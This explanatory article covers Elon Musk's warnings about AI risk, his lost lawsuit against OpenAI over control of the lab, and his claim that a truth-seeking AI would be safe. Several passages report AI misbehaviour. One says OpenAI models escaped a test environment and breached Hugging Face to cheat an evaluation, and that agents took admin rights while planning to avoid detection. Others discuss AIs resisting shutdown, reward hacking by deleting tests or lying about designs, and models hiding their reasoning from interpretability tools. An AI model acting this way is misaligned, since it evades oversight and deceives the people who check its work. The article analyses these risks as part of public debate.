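# Elon Musk on AI risk: his warnings, his dispute with OpenAI and xAI's "truth-seeking" AI

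## Musk's warnings about AI and what he wants done about it

Elon Musk, the world's richest person, has warned since 2014 that artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity. He founded the rocket maker SpaceX in 2002 and has run the electric-car maker Tesla since 2008. In 2015 he co-founded OpenAI, the laboratory that later made ChatGPT; he left its board in 2018 and later sued it. He bought the social network Twitter in 2022 and renamed it X. In 2023 he founded his own AI company, xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot. xAI took over X in March 2025, SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and the AI business is now called SpaceXAI. SpaceX has since listed its shares on the stock market, and Musk holds more than 80% of the votes, according to The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*.

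Over those years he has claimed that AI is an extreme danger that needs public oversight, that no single company or person should control it, and that an AI built to seek the truth would be safe. The last two claims are largely his ideas for dealing with the danger.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can. Musk usually describes it as AI that is "as smart as any human", though he sometimes sets the higher standard of being smarter than the smartest human. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human, or than all humans together. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend, and also of choosing goals that are good for people, since a system could do exactly what its owner wanted and still be a disaster for everyone else.

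### The danger he describes

In August 2014 Musk recommended *Superintelligence*, a new book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, to his Twitter followers and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Bostrom argues that intelligence does not determine goals, so a very capable system could have almost any goal, including a trivial one. Yet nearly every goal would give the system reason to gather resources and resist shutdown, since it could not pursue the goal while switched off. If such a system quickly improved itself past human ability, its makers might not get a second chance to set its goals.

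Two months later, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Musk said that with AI "we are summoning the demon". He compared developers to the man in stories who has a pentagram and holy water and is sure he can control the demon he summons. Bostrom's argument does not depend on AI being malicious like a demon, so a comparison Musk made in the 2018 documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?* fits it better. He likened humanity to an anthill in the path of a new road whose builders have nothing against ants.

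He also paid for research, giving $10 million in January 2015 to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and others had set up the year before to reduce extreme risks from technology. That summer the institute awarded its first grants, about $7 million for 37 projects. Very few people worked on AI safety at the time.

Many AI researchers thought Musk's warnings were silly. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, said in 2015 that he did not work on keeping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. His joke implied that the problem was remote and that nobody could do useful work on it before the technology existed.

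Ng's argument that the danger is remote has not held up. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for hosting AI models. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, they did it to cheat on an internal evaluation. The incident fell far short of extinction, but eleven years after Ng's remark it fit the pattern in Bostrom's book, in which a system pursues a petty goal by taking access nobody gave it. A more current version of Ng's view treats safety as ordinary engineering. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, argued in September 2026 that the industry should concentrate on building AI safely instead of slowing down, according to 澎湃新闻's *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026).

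### How soon, and how likely

Unlike Ng, who gave no date, Musk has given many, and some have now passed. The table lists forecasts from his July 2020 interview with *The New York Times*, a March 2024 post on X, and his appearance on the Moonshots podcast, released in January 2026 and summarised by the blogger kellychang2713 (2026) in *Elon Musk (Moonshots)*. The latest forecast comes from his July 2026 interview with Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, transcribed in *Elon Musk on AI* (2026).

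| Made | Forecast | Due | What AI could do by then | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | AI "vastly smarter than humans" in under five years | July 2025 | Reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while failing at long projects that ordinary staff complete | Missed |
| March 2024 | AI smarter than any single human in 2025, and than all humans combined by 2029 | End of 2025; 2029 | At the end of 2025, finish many software tasks that take a person an hour or two, and fail at most that take days | First part missed; second cannot yet be scored |
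| January 2026 | AGI in 2026; AI beyond all humans combined by 2030 | End of 2026; 2030 | By early December 2026, break out of test environments and find new attacks on encryption | Cannot yet be scored |
| July 2026 | AI beyond the sum of human intelligence in about five years | About 2031 | Not yet due | Cannot yet be scored |
| March 2024 | A 10 to 20% chance that AI ends humanity | No date | No deadline to measure against | Cannot be scored |

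The forecast for 2026 has a few weeks left, and whether it proves correct will depend on how strictly one reads "any intellectual task". Current systems do things that hardly any human can. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that unreleased models from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had discovered a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards, although the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power.

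In March 2024 Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than all humans combined within five years. In July 2026 he still put this about five years away, so his date for superintelligence had slipped by roughly two years. His forecasts are therefore poor evidence about the exact year, but they were a better guide to the general direction than the Mars comparison was.

The figure in the last row comes from a conference in March 2024, where Musk said he probably agreed with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that the risk was about 10 or 20%. He has described the risk differently at other times. In 2023 he called annihilation "a small likelihood", though not zero, as Business2Community reported. At the launch of the Grok 4 model in July 2025 he thought AI would "most likely" be good for mankind, according to Fortune (2025). When Minton Beddoes asked him about the 10 to 20% figure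 in July 2026, he replied only that the risk was "not zero". She asked again, and he talked about the heat death of the universe. The transcript's publisher says in a summary at the top that he still holds the old figure, but his answers in *Elon Musk on AI* do not confirm this.

Nobody can check the accuracy of such an estimate, because humanity's survival to any given date is about as consistent with a 1% risk as with a 10% risk. But someone who believes the estimate should still act on it. Minton Beddoes asked Musk whether he would board one of his own rockets at those odds. People who thought a rocket had a one-in-ten chance of exploding would accept a long delay to fix it.

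### From "press pause" to peer review

For a decade Musk drew roughly that conclusion. In July 2017 he told a meeting of US state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilisation. He argued that governments normally regulate after something has gone wrong, and that with AI this would be too late. Doug Ducey, then governor of Arizona, objected to writing rules before anyone knew what they were for. Musk answered that a regulator should first learn what the companies were doing and then write rules.

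In March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, Musk and more than 1,000 others signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute. The signers asked laboratories to "immediately pause" work on models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months (Axios, *Key lines from Elon Musk, others' call to pause AI development*, 2023). In passages quoted by TheBlaze, they asked for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree to one quickly. The laboratories did not pause, and as Fortune (2023) pointed out, the signers had not defined how to measure a model's power, which would have made verification hard.

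Musk had already registered xAI as a company earlier that month. When he announced it in July 2023, he said that he would pause superintelligence if he could, but that a pause did not seem realistic. He also said he had argued for AI oversight in meetings with officials in China, TechCentral reported. That November, around the time of the British government's AI safety summit, he said that regulation "will be annoying" but that having a referee was a good thing (Seal, 2023, *Elon Musk says AI regulation 'will be annoying'*).

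His most concrete support for regulation came in August 2024, for a California bill known as SB 1047. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to:

- write and follow a safety plan, and keep the means to shut the model down;
- take reasonable care that the model did not help cause mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage;
- pay for a yearly outside audit.

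The bill would have let California's attorney general sue violators. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Musk said it was a tough call and would upset some people, but that California should probably pass the bill. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. Musk's support for the bill counts for more than his speeches because its text was specific and binding and would have applied to xAI.

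By July 2026 Musk's tone had changed, and his philosophy was now "let's enjoy the ride". He told Minton Beddoes, "I can't see any way to really stop this incredible momentum." Even if there were a stop button, he said, "we probably shouldn't press it", because the most likely outcome was abundance for all.

Musk still thinks, as he did in 2023, that nobody can stop AI. He has changed his mind about whether he would stop it if he could, and the reason he gives is weak. Even if abundance is the most likely outcome, catastrophe can still have a one-in-ten chance, and extinction would prevent the abundance that a pause would only delay. To justify not pressing the button at anything like his old odds, he would have to show that a delay would not improve safety or would itself do great harm.

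In the same interview, Musk proposed peer review between competitors. Leading companies would hold a call every few weeks about safety and security, and each would give its rivals a week or two of early access to a new model before release. Governments would step in only if a company refused to fix a problem that others had flagged. He argued that officials lack the technical understanding to judge whether a model should be released. The idea builds on a suggestion by Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, that the US government set up a body through which the industry would test its own models. The Economist reported that Musk also wanted to include Chinese laboratories, with warnings going to both the American and Chinese governments.

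At the All-In Summit, a business conference in Los Angeles, on 15 September 2026, he explained how the scheme would work. *马斯克提出AI安全新思路*, by 李, gives the longest account. Each company would let its competitors query its new model and run their own safety tests on it. Developers who write their own tests miss things, much as authors overlook their own typing errors, and a model trained towards a known test may have learned only how to pass it. Several unfamiliar tests are harder to pass this way. He answered the worry that rivals would use their access to copy the model by saying that logs of their queries would expose them. He compared the scheme to film ratings, which Hollywood set up under the threat of government censorship, and stressed that it could start at once, perhaps followed later by a regulator created by Congress.

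The proposal has some merit, because rivals have the skill to find flaws and a motive to report them. It would also go beyond current practice. The big American laboratories already share information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, but they do not show one another unreleased models, and Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that xAI is not a member. But rivals also have a motive to exaggerate flaws, or to go easy on one another in the hope of the same treatment. And a review just before release would not prevent incidents during development, such as the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during OpenAI's internal testing.

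The proposal also reverses his 2017 position. He told the governors then that oversight had to come before the harm, but now he wants companies to act first, with government as the last resort. He defends this order as faster, and told Minton Beddoes that the reviews should begin immediately and that even six months was a long time to wait. Legislatures are slow, so it is fair to start with voluntary reviews, but that is a poor reason to delay legislation as well.

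### "Dario is right"

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", asking the industry to increase AI's capabilities more slowly so that safety work could catch up. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) summarizes his plan as outside evaluators working inside the laboratories with the same access as employees, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and eventually a global agreement that included China. Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, agreed within hours and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk replied, "Dario is right." *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace by the end of that day.

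Three days later, at the All-In Summit, Musk narrowed his earlier statement. He agreed with Amodei about how grave the danger was, and said it might grow exponentially as models improved, but he was not endorsing a particular regulatory plan. 澎湃新闻 also reported that he had not accepted Amodei's package of slowdown and regulation as a whole. VandeHei and Allen therefore slightly overstated his support when they wrote in December that he had "backed the direction" of the September call, since he had agreed only with its assessment of the danger.

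The July break-in had evidently alarmed Musk. He said at the summit that a swarm of AI agents had attacked Hugging Face for a week and gained administrator rights on OpenAI's own servers before OpenAI noticed, and that records of their reasoning showed them planning how to avoid detection. He concluded that any sufficiently smart model seems to try to escape its restrictions. His tone was much darker than in his "enjoy the ride" remark eight weeks earlier.

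He also mocked his competitors for announcing a 10% chance of wiping out humanity and then asking investors how many shares they wanted. But SpaceX, which owns xAI, had sold its own shares to the public that year, and Musk had himself put the chance as high as 20%.

Grech complains that Musk gave up nothing by saying the three words. President Trump rejected the idea of pacing AI almost at once, and Grech, writing on 17 September, accused both Musk and Altman of saying nothing further in its defence. That is partly right about Musk, who repeated the warning at the summit but backed away from the remedy. On 29 September he joined Trump and the heads of other companies in signing a voluntary accord at the White House. The signers promised robust internal controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding",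 according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The outside auditor goes beyond Musk's July proposal, but the accord has no legal force, and VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's essay.

On 30 November Amodei went further and asked Congress for mandatory audits and the power to block dangerous training. OpenAI's leaders called the same day for shared limits on superintelligence. VandeHei and Allen do not list Musk among the executives who spoke out that week. David Sacks, a White House adviser, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that giant companies can afford but start-ups cannot.

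### Why he builds it anyway

Musk has given the same explanation for taking part in AI development since 2023. In an October 2026 interview with his biographer Walter Isaacson, he said that the threat to human survival remained and that no individual could call off a worldwide technological race. He could either watch or take part, and taking part would at least give him some influence over how the models turn out, according to 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026). He told The Economist, more wearily, that one could be sad about it "or join the club".

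An obvious objection is that joining the AI race speeds it up, and the best evidence for this comes from Musk himself. He told Minton Beddoes that he had created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, that Anthropic had then spun out of OpenAI and become the leader, and that these steps had "knock-on effects that accelerated AI", which he had not intended. He concluded that AI would accelerate whatever anyone did, but the same history could equally show that the race speeds up when people who distrust the existing laboratories found new ones. Each company can justify going ahead by saying that the others will do so regardless, and in going ahead it gives the others the same justification. The Economist also suspected that looking on the bright side of AI "conveniently serves his own interests".

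His defence can still work if a safety-minded participant changes how the others behave or how the law develops, which is why critics point to xAI's lawsuits. In December 2025 the company sued California over a law that makes developers publish a summary of their training data. xAI argued that this information is a trade secret, so forcing the company to disclose it amounts to taking property without payment, and that the state was compelling it to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. In April 2026 xAI sued Colorado over a law that required companies to take reasonable care against discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring, lending and housing. The company said this would force it to build the state's opinions on contested questions into Grok, in breach of the constitutional right to free speech.

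xAI's side has a reasonable answer to the charge of hypocrisy. Musk's warnings concern catastrophe, and neither law does. He supported SB 1047, which was about catastrophe. When the European Union offered AI companies a code of practice in 2025, xAI signed the chapter on safety and security and refused the rest, calling the copyright rules overreach. A person can consistently want the state to guard against mass death and keep out of arguments about bias and training data. The California case sits awkwardly with what he told the governors in 2017, that oversight should begin with learning what the companies are doing, but a public summary of training data would tell a regulator little about whether a model is dangerous. The lawsuits are weaker evidence against him than his own July 2026 proposal, which deals with catastrophic risk directly and lets the government act only after a company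 has ignored its competitors' warning.

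## The dispute with OpenAI over who should control advanced AI

Musk has said he founded OpenAI because no single company or person should control AGI, and his opponents claim the same principle. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Altman told a jury in 2026 that they started the laboratory because "we didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person," and that good intentions made no difference. Each man accuses the other of betraying their original aim.

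### A counterweight to Google

In January 2014, Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory that aimed to build AGI. Musk had been an early investor and, according to Isaacson's biography, had tried to raise money for a rival offer. He was also falling out with his friend Larry Page, Google's co-founder and chief executive at the time. By Musk's account, he told Page he worried that machines might replace humanity, and Page called him a "speciesist", meaning someone who unfairly favours his own species.

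The main source for the story is Musk himself. Tegmark heard the two men argue at a party in the Napa Valley and described a similar exchange in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. But he is an ally of Musk's, and accounts differ even on the year. Page has not given his side in public. Even if he made the remark, it would be better evidence of his philosophy than of Google's plans. Musk's fear of DeepMind is better documented. In a February 2016 email, he wrote that it would be very bad news if the laboratory won, given its "one mind to rule the world" philosophy.

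Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk in May 2015 that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. According to TIME (2026), the founders worried about AI being developed by Google and controlled by other billionaires. In June Altman proposed a five-person governing board made up of himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires. Musk agreed, but the board was never formed. When OpenAI opened in December 2015, the early safeguard against control by one person was that Altman and Musk shared control as co-chairs.

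OpenAI was founded as a nonprofit, so it had no shareholders and had to use its assets for its stated purpose. Its founders wrote in the certificate of incorporation that it did not exist for anyone's private gain. They announced $1 billion in pledges, of which Musk eventually gave about $38 million. He was less attached to the nonprofit form than he later suggested. Weeks before the launch, he emailed Altman that the structure did not seem optimal and that an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it would probably be better.

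### The fight over shares and votes

By the summer of 2017 the founders had concluded that AGI would take far more computing power than donations could buy. Musk, Altman, Greg Brockman, who was chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, who led the research, began negotiating the creation of a for-profit company. OpenAI published many of their emails in 2024, after Musk had sued. As a party to the lawsuit, OpenAI chose which ones to release, but Musk's lawyers also filed the most important exchange.

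Musk asked for a majority of the shares, control of the board at the start, and the post of chief executive. He wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 members or perhaps 16. In September 2017 he had a company called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies registered for the purpose.

Brockman and Sutskever objected in a message on 20 September. They wrote that Musk had told them he did not want to control the final AGI, but had shown during the negotiation that absolute control mattered a great deal to him. They said OpenAI's goal was to "avoid an AGI dictatorship", which Musk feared Hassabis would create at DeepMind. They therefore saw no sense in a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose to, when other structures were available. They also asked Altman, who wanted to be chief executive too,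 why the title mattered so much to him and how it fitted with his political goals.

Musk replied that he had had enough. He told them to either do something on their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to stay. Otherwise, he wrote, he was a fool providing free money for their start-up. Altman answered that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

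Musk expected to supply much of the money, and founders who do that often start with control, so his request was not outrageous by business standards. But his co-founders had the better argument, because a majority shareholder who promises to give up control later can usually change his mind. If AGI was as dangerous as Musk said, that promise needed to be binding. In January 2026, OpenAI added that Musk had wanted full control because he had suffered from not having it before, and that in discussing succession, he had talked about his children controlling AGI. That account comes from his opponents, and the case against his 2017 terms does not depend on it.

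Early in 2018, Musk forwarded an email proposing that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla, which would fund it. He called this "exactly right" because, he said, only Tesla could hope to rival Google. His co-founders refused to put the laboratory inside a company he ran, and he left the board that February. OpenAI announced that he was leaving to avoid a conflict with Tesla's own AI work. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that Musk testified at the trial that he left after his co-founders decided on a for-profit and would not give him a fair share of it. Altman and Brockman testified that he had demanded control, stopped funding OpenAI when they refused, and left it for dead.

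OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in March 2019, controlled by the nonprofit's board. It capped investors' returns, at first at 100 times their investment, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

Altman's record on control is also open to criticism. "The board can fire me," he said in a June 2023 interview, and he called that important. The board fired him that November, saying he had not been consistently candid. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within days. Two of the directors who had removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats. The board had the legal power to dismiss him but could not keep him out once the staff and the main investor took his side. Musk's control over xAI is more formal. He holds a majority of the votes in its parent company, so nobody can dismiss him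 without his consent. By the standard that Brockman and Sutskever set in 2017, Musk's present arrangement is worse than OpenAI's, though OpenAI's safeguard failed in its one serious test so far.

### What Musk asked the court to do

Musk sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024, dropped the case in June, and sued again in federal court on 5 August. Over the next two years judge and parties narrowed a long list of claims to the three that reached a jury:

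- Breach of charitable trust. Someone who accepts money for a charitable purpose must use it for that purpose. Musk argued that his donations came with the condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit working for humanity, and that Altman and Brockman broke it.
- Unjust enrichment. He argued that the two men and OpenAI had profited from his gifts in a way that the law should make them give back.
- Aiding the breach. Microsoft, he argued, knowingly helped, above all with its $10 billion investment in 2023.

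Musk wanted the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure, remove Altman from the board, and order damages for OpenAI's charitable arm rather than for himself. Goldman (2026) reported that he sought about $150 billion, in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*.

OpenAI answered that nobody had promised Musk that it would always remain a nonprofit. In its request for judgment without a trial, OpenAI (2025) also argued that he had no right to bring the trust claim, because his money had reached the laboratory through charitable funds that were legally the donors. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused the request in January 2026. She said there was "plenty of evidence" to put before a jury, according to Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al*.

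The evidence on the promise is mixed. Musk had suggested an ordinary company in 2015 and negotiated for one in 2017, so he can hardly have thought that a for-profit would in itself betray the mission. But his final position in September 2017 was that he would fund only a nonprofit, and Altman then assured him he was keen on one. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop takes over the building and sells the Picassos. The nonprofit still owns about a quarter of a company that investors value at $852 billion, which on paper makes it one of the richest charities in the world. The size of that shareholding does not refute Molo's comparison, because the comparison is about control.

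People with no stake in xAI made that argument too. Geoffrey Hinton opposed the restructuring, as did twelve former OpenAI employees, who asked in April 2025 to file a brief explaining that the nonprofit's control had been central to how the company recruited them. Encode, a youth-led AI safety group, had filed a brief in December 2024. OpenAI later suspected Musk of backing its critics and subpoenaed Encode for documents. Nathan Calvin, who leads Encode's legal work on the restructuring, denied that Musk had any part in that work. These critics wanted the nonprofit to keep control of OpenAI, and none asked for Musk to run it.

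### The $97.4 billion bid

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a more conventional company, which the nonprofit would no longer control. Musk asked the court to stop this while the case went on. Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025 but offered an early trial, which Musk's lawyer accepted, as Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports.

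On 10 February 2025, Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, including its control of the company. A charity that gives up something valuable must receive a fair price, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware had to be satisfied that the nonprofit would. The Information, a technology news site, had reported in late 2024 that the nonprofit would get at least a quarter of the new company, worth nearly $40 billion at the valuation of the time. Musk's offer was more than twice that, which made $40 billion hard to defend as a fair price. OpenAI's board rejected the offer within days, saying the nonprofit was not for sale.

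The bid's effect on the final price is unclear. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit received a 26% stake, barely more than the share reported before the bid. The stake was worth about $130 billion, mainly because investors' valuation of OpenAI had risen from $157 billion to $500 billion. OpenAI made a larger concession on control. In May 2025, after talks with the two attorneys general, it dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's authority, and the nonprofit kept the right to appoint the company's directors.

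OpenAI filed counterclaims against Musk in April 2025, calling his bid a sham meant to scare off investors and disrupt the restructuring for xAI's benefit. Musk's lawyers had told the court that he would withdraw the offer if OpenAI stayed a charity. Either side could cite this, OpenAI to argue that he never wanted to buy and Musk to argue that he cared about the charity. Gonzalez Rogers let the counterclaims go forward in August 2025, The American Bazaar reported. The ruling meant only that they would be valid if OpenAI's allegations were true. Later that month a magistrate judge postponed OpenAI's demands for documents about the offer, so nobody has yet tested the allegation that it was a sham.

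A sincere bid would have fitted Musk's stated principle badly. It would have given the owner of one leading AI laboratory control of another.

### The trial

Jurors in Oakland, California, heard three weeks of evidence starting in late April 2026. Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to hear evidence on whether AI could wipe out humanity, so the argument over who had betrayed OpenAI largely left out the danger that had led its founders to create it. Her decision made legal sense because the claims depended on promises, money and dates, and frightening testimony about the future could have swayed jurors without helping them decide any of those.

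Musk's best evidence came from Brockman's personal journal. Brockman had written in OpenAI's early days that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out. He also revealed in court that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. Together these suggested that he knew the move was wrong and grew very rich from it. But in the journal he was troubled by excluding Musk, which is different from betraying the public, and the entry fits OpenAI's account that Musk had wanted a for-profit. Musk's side also attacked Altman's honesty, using Toner and McCauley's testimony about his 2023 firing.

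OpenAI's best evidence was the history of the negotiations. Altman and Brockman described Musk's demand for control and his attempt to fold OpenAI into Tesla, and their lawyer, William Savitt, argued that only Musk's own testimony supported Musk's version. The emails support Savitt on the question of control, though the journal supports Musk more than Savitt acknowledged. Musk's position as a competitor also hurt him. He was asking the court to take apart OpenAI after testifying that xAI had partly used OpenAI's models to develop its own.

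The jury's role was advisory, so the judge would make the final decision. On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The court had begun hearing about damages, and Musk's expert had spent an hour tracing $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations when a clerk interrupted to announce the verdict. Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once and dismissed the claims.

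### Why Musk was too late

A statute of limitations sets a deadline for bringing a claim, counted from when the claimant knew or should have known of the harm. According to The American Bazaar, each of Musk's claims had its own cut-off date. If he knew or should have known of the harm before that date, the claim failed regardless of its merits.

| Claim | Date of suit | Time allowed | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
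| Breach of charitable trust | 5 August 2024 | Three years | 5 August 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | 5 August 2024 | Two years | 5 August 2022 |
| Aiding the breach (Microsoft) | 14 November 2024 | Three years | 14 November 2021 |

OpenAI argued that Musk's direct donations stopped in 2017 and that it set up the for-profit arm in 2019, both well before all three dates. Musk replied that the breach was not complete until Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the limits on profit, or at least that he did not know of it until then. His argument has some force because, under the 2019 structure, the nonprofit was still in charge and investors' returns were capped.

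It is hard to believe that Musk suspected nothing. In September 2020, almost a year before the earliest cut-off, he posted that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft", which had just obtained an exclusive licence to OpenAI's GPT-3 model.

No court has decided whether OpenAI broke a charitable trust. The verdict form, published by The Decoder (2026), shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said the only open question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen the charity, but the jury did not find that they had stolen anything. Savitt called the verdict substantive and said it exposed Musk's claims as stories. That also overstates the verdict, because jurors could have believed that OpenAI broke its word in 2019 and still have had to rule against Musk. The jurors did reject Musk's account of when he learned of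 the alleged breach, which weakens his portrayal of himself as a donor whom OpenAI kept uninformed.

### What is still in court

Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he also called Gonzalez Rogers a "terrible activist Oakland judge" who had used the jury as a fig leaf. His appeal looks unlikely to succeed, because the date he learned of the harm is a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn factual findings made at trial. Gonzalez Rogers also said that substantial evidence supported the jury's finding. Musk would probably have a better chance arguing that she misapplied the law on deadlines.

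The verdict left Musk's antitrust claims against OpenAI for a possible second phase. Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*, thought the trial had made those claims harder to prove, since Gonzalez Rogers said she had learned from it that the industry has plenty of competition. By early December 2026, there was no reported ruling on the appeal, the antitrust claims or OpenAI's counterclaims over the bid.

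xAI has fought OpenAI in two other cases. In June 2026 a San Francisco judge dismissed its trade-secret suit because it had not shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to steal secrets, according to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), and xAI appealed in July. In the other, X and xAI accuse Apple and OpenAI of conspiring to monopolise the market for chatbots; Apple settled in September on undisclosed terms, and OpenAI is due to face a jury in Fort Worth, Texas, in March 2027, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026) reports.

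## The argument that a truth-seeking AI would be safe

Since 2023, Musk has said that AI should aim for truth. In April of that year he told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson that he would start "TruthGPT", a "maximum truth-seeking AI that tries to understand the nature of the universe". He thought this might be the best path to safety, because such an AI would be unlikely to annihilate humans when "we are an interesting part of the universe", according to Inquirer Technology's *Elon Musk says he will start ‘TruthGPT’ AI* (2023). In the same interview he accused OpenAI of "training the AI to lie", TechCentral reported.

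Musk kept the idea behind TruthGPT after the name was dropped. When he launched xAI that July, he said its purpose was to understand the universe and that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking" (Shin, 2023, *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*). By late 2025 he had added beauty to curiosity and truth, Newsio (2025) reported. He gave the fullest version of the argument in February 2026, in a long interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Stripe co-founder John Collison. He treated xAI's mission statement as a safety plan, saying that to the degree Grok adheres to it, "I think the future will be very good."

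In these statements "truth-seeking" covers at least five qualities. Accuracy means having true beliefs. Honesty means saying what one believes, so a well-informed swindler is accurate but dishonest. Curiosity is wanting to find out more, political neutrality is not favouring a side, and benevolence is caring how others fare. Musk moves between them quickly. When Patel asked how he would keep Grok truth-seeking as it got smarter, he began by saying Grok should say things that are "correct, not politically correct", which turns a question about accuracy into one about politics. Benevolence matters most for human survival, and he hopes the other qualities will produce it.

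Musk has never set his argument out in steps, but it depends on roughly these premises:

1. Developers can give an AI the goal of understanding the universe.
2. Understanding the universe requires intelligence and consciousness to continue.
3. Humans are more interesting than rocks, so a curious AI would keep them.
4. Seeking truth in science brings good values with it.
5. Forcing an AI to lie makes it dangerous.

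### 1. Can developers give an AI this goal?

The blogger Scott Alexander raised the basic difficulty within days of xAI's launch, in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). Developers steer models with reinforcement learning, which rewards some behaviour and penalises the rest. But developers see only a model's behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training.

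Suppose developers reward an AI for acting curious, and it uncovers Mayan cities in Guatemala and sends probes to the moons of Neptune. It would pass the same tests whether it had learned to love discovery, to maximise its knowledge of where every atom in the solar system is, or to prefer complexity in the mathematical sense. If it had learned the second goal and became powerful enough, the surest way to achieve it would be to empty the solar system. If it had learned the third, it would prefer random noise to people, because noise is more complex in that sense.

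Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that "nobody knows how to engineer exact desires into AI." They cite Grok's public misbehaviour in 2025 as an early example of this problem.

Musk concedes part of this. "These things are only probabilities, they're not certainties," he told Patel, adding that trying was better than not trying. That is true, but it is equally true of any other decent goal, and Musk did not say how high he thought the probability was.

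Patel raised the problem of reward hacking, in which a model collects its reward without doing the task, for instance by deleting the test its code was supposed to pass. He imagined a model designing a SpaceX engine that no engineer could follow, and earning its reward by lying about the design. "Reality is the best verifier," Musk answered. He argued that future models will learn by designing things and testing them against the laws of physics, and that a rocket with a design error blows up. Patel objected that the model could satisfy the laws of physics and still lie to people about what it had done. A test firing can show whether the engine works, but not whether the model described the design truthfully or what else it built in. Musk answered that the model must at least know what is physically real, and that humans fool one another all the time. But a model also has to know what is real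 to lie well, so testing against physics rewards accuracy but does little to make the model honest.

Musk gave a better answer when he said he wanted "debuggers" that trace a mistake or an attempted deception back through the model, down to single neurons if necessary. They would show whether it came from the original training data or from a later stage. He praised Anthropic's work on this and said xAI was working on it too. A tool that reliably revealed a model's goals would largely answer Alexander's objection. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, suspects that Musk would train models against what such tools find, which could teach the models to hide their reasoning from the tools. Musk did not say he would do this. He called the problem solvable, but it has not yet been solved.

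### 2. Does understanding the universe require minds like ours?

Musk told Patel that to understand the universe, "you have to be curious and you have to exist." He concluded that an AI with xAI's mission would want intelligence to increase, diversify and last longer. He thinks it would also want consciousness, because understanding requires it.

Mowshowitz points out that Musk expects AI to be conscious and more intelligent than humans. It could then do all the understanding itself, so the premise gives a reason to protect minds, but not human minds in particular. Musk seems to partly accept this. He said that consciousness was the important thing and that a future with intelligence would be good, "ideally" with human intelligence included. He added that he was "very pro-human" and wanted people "along for the ride".

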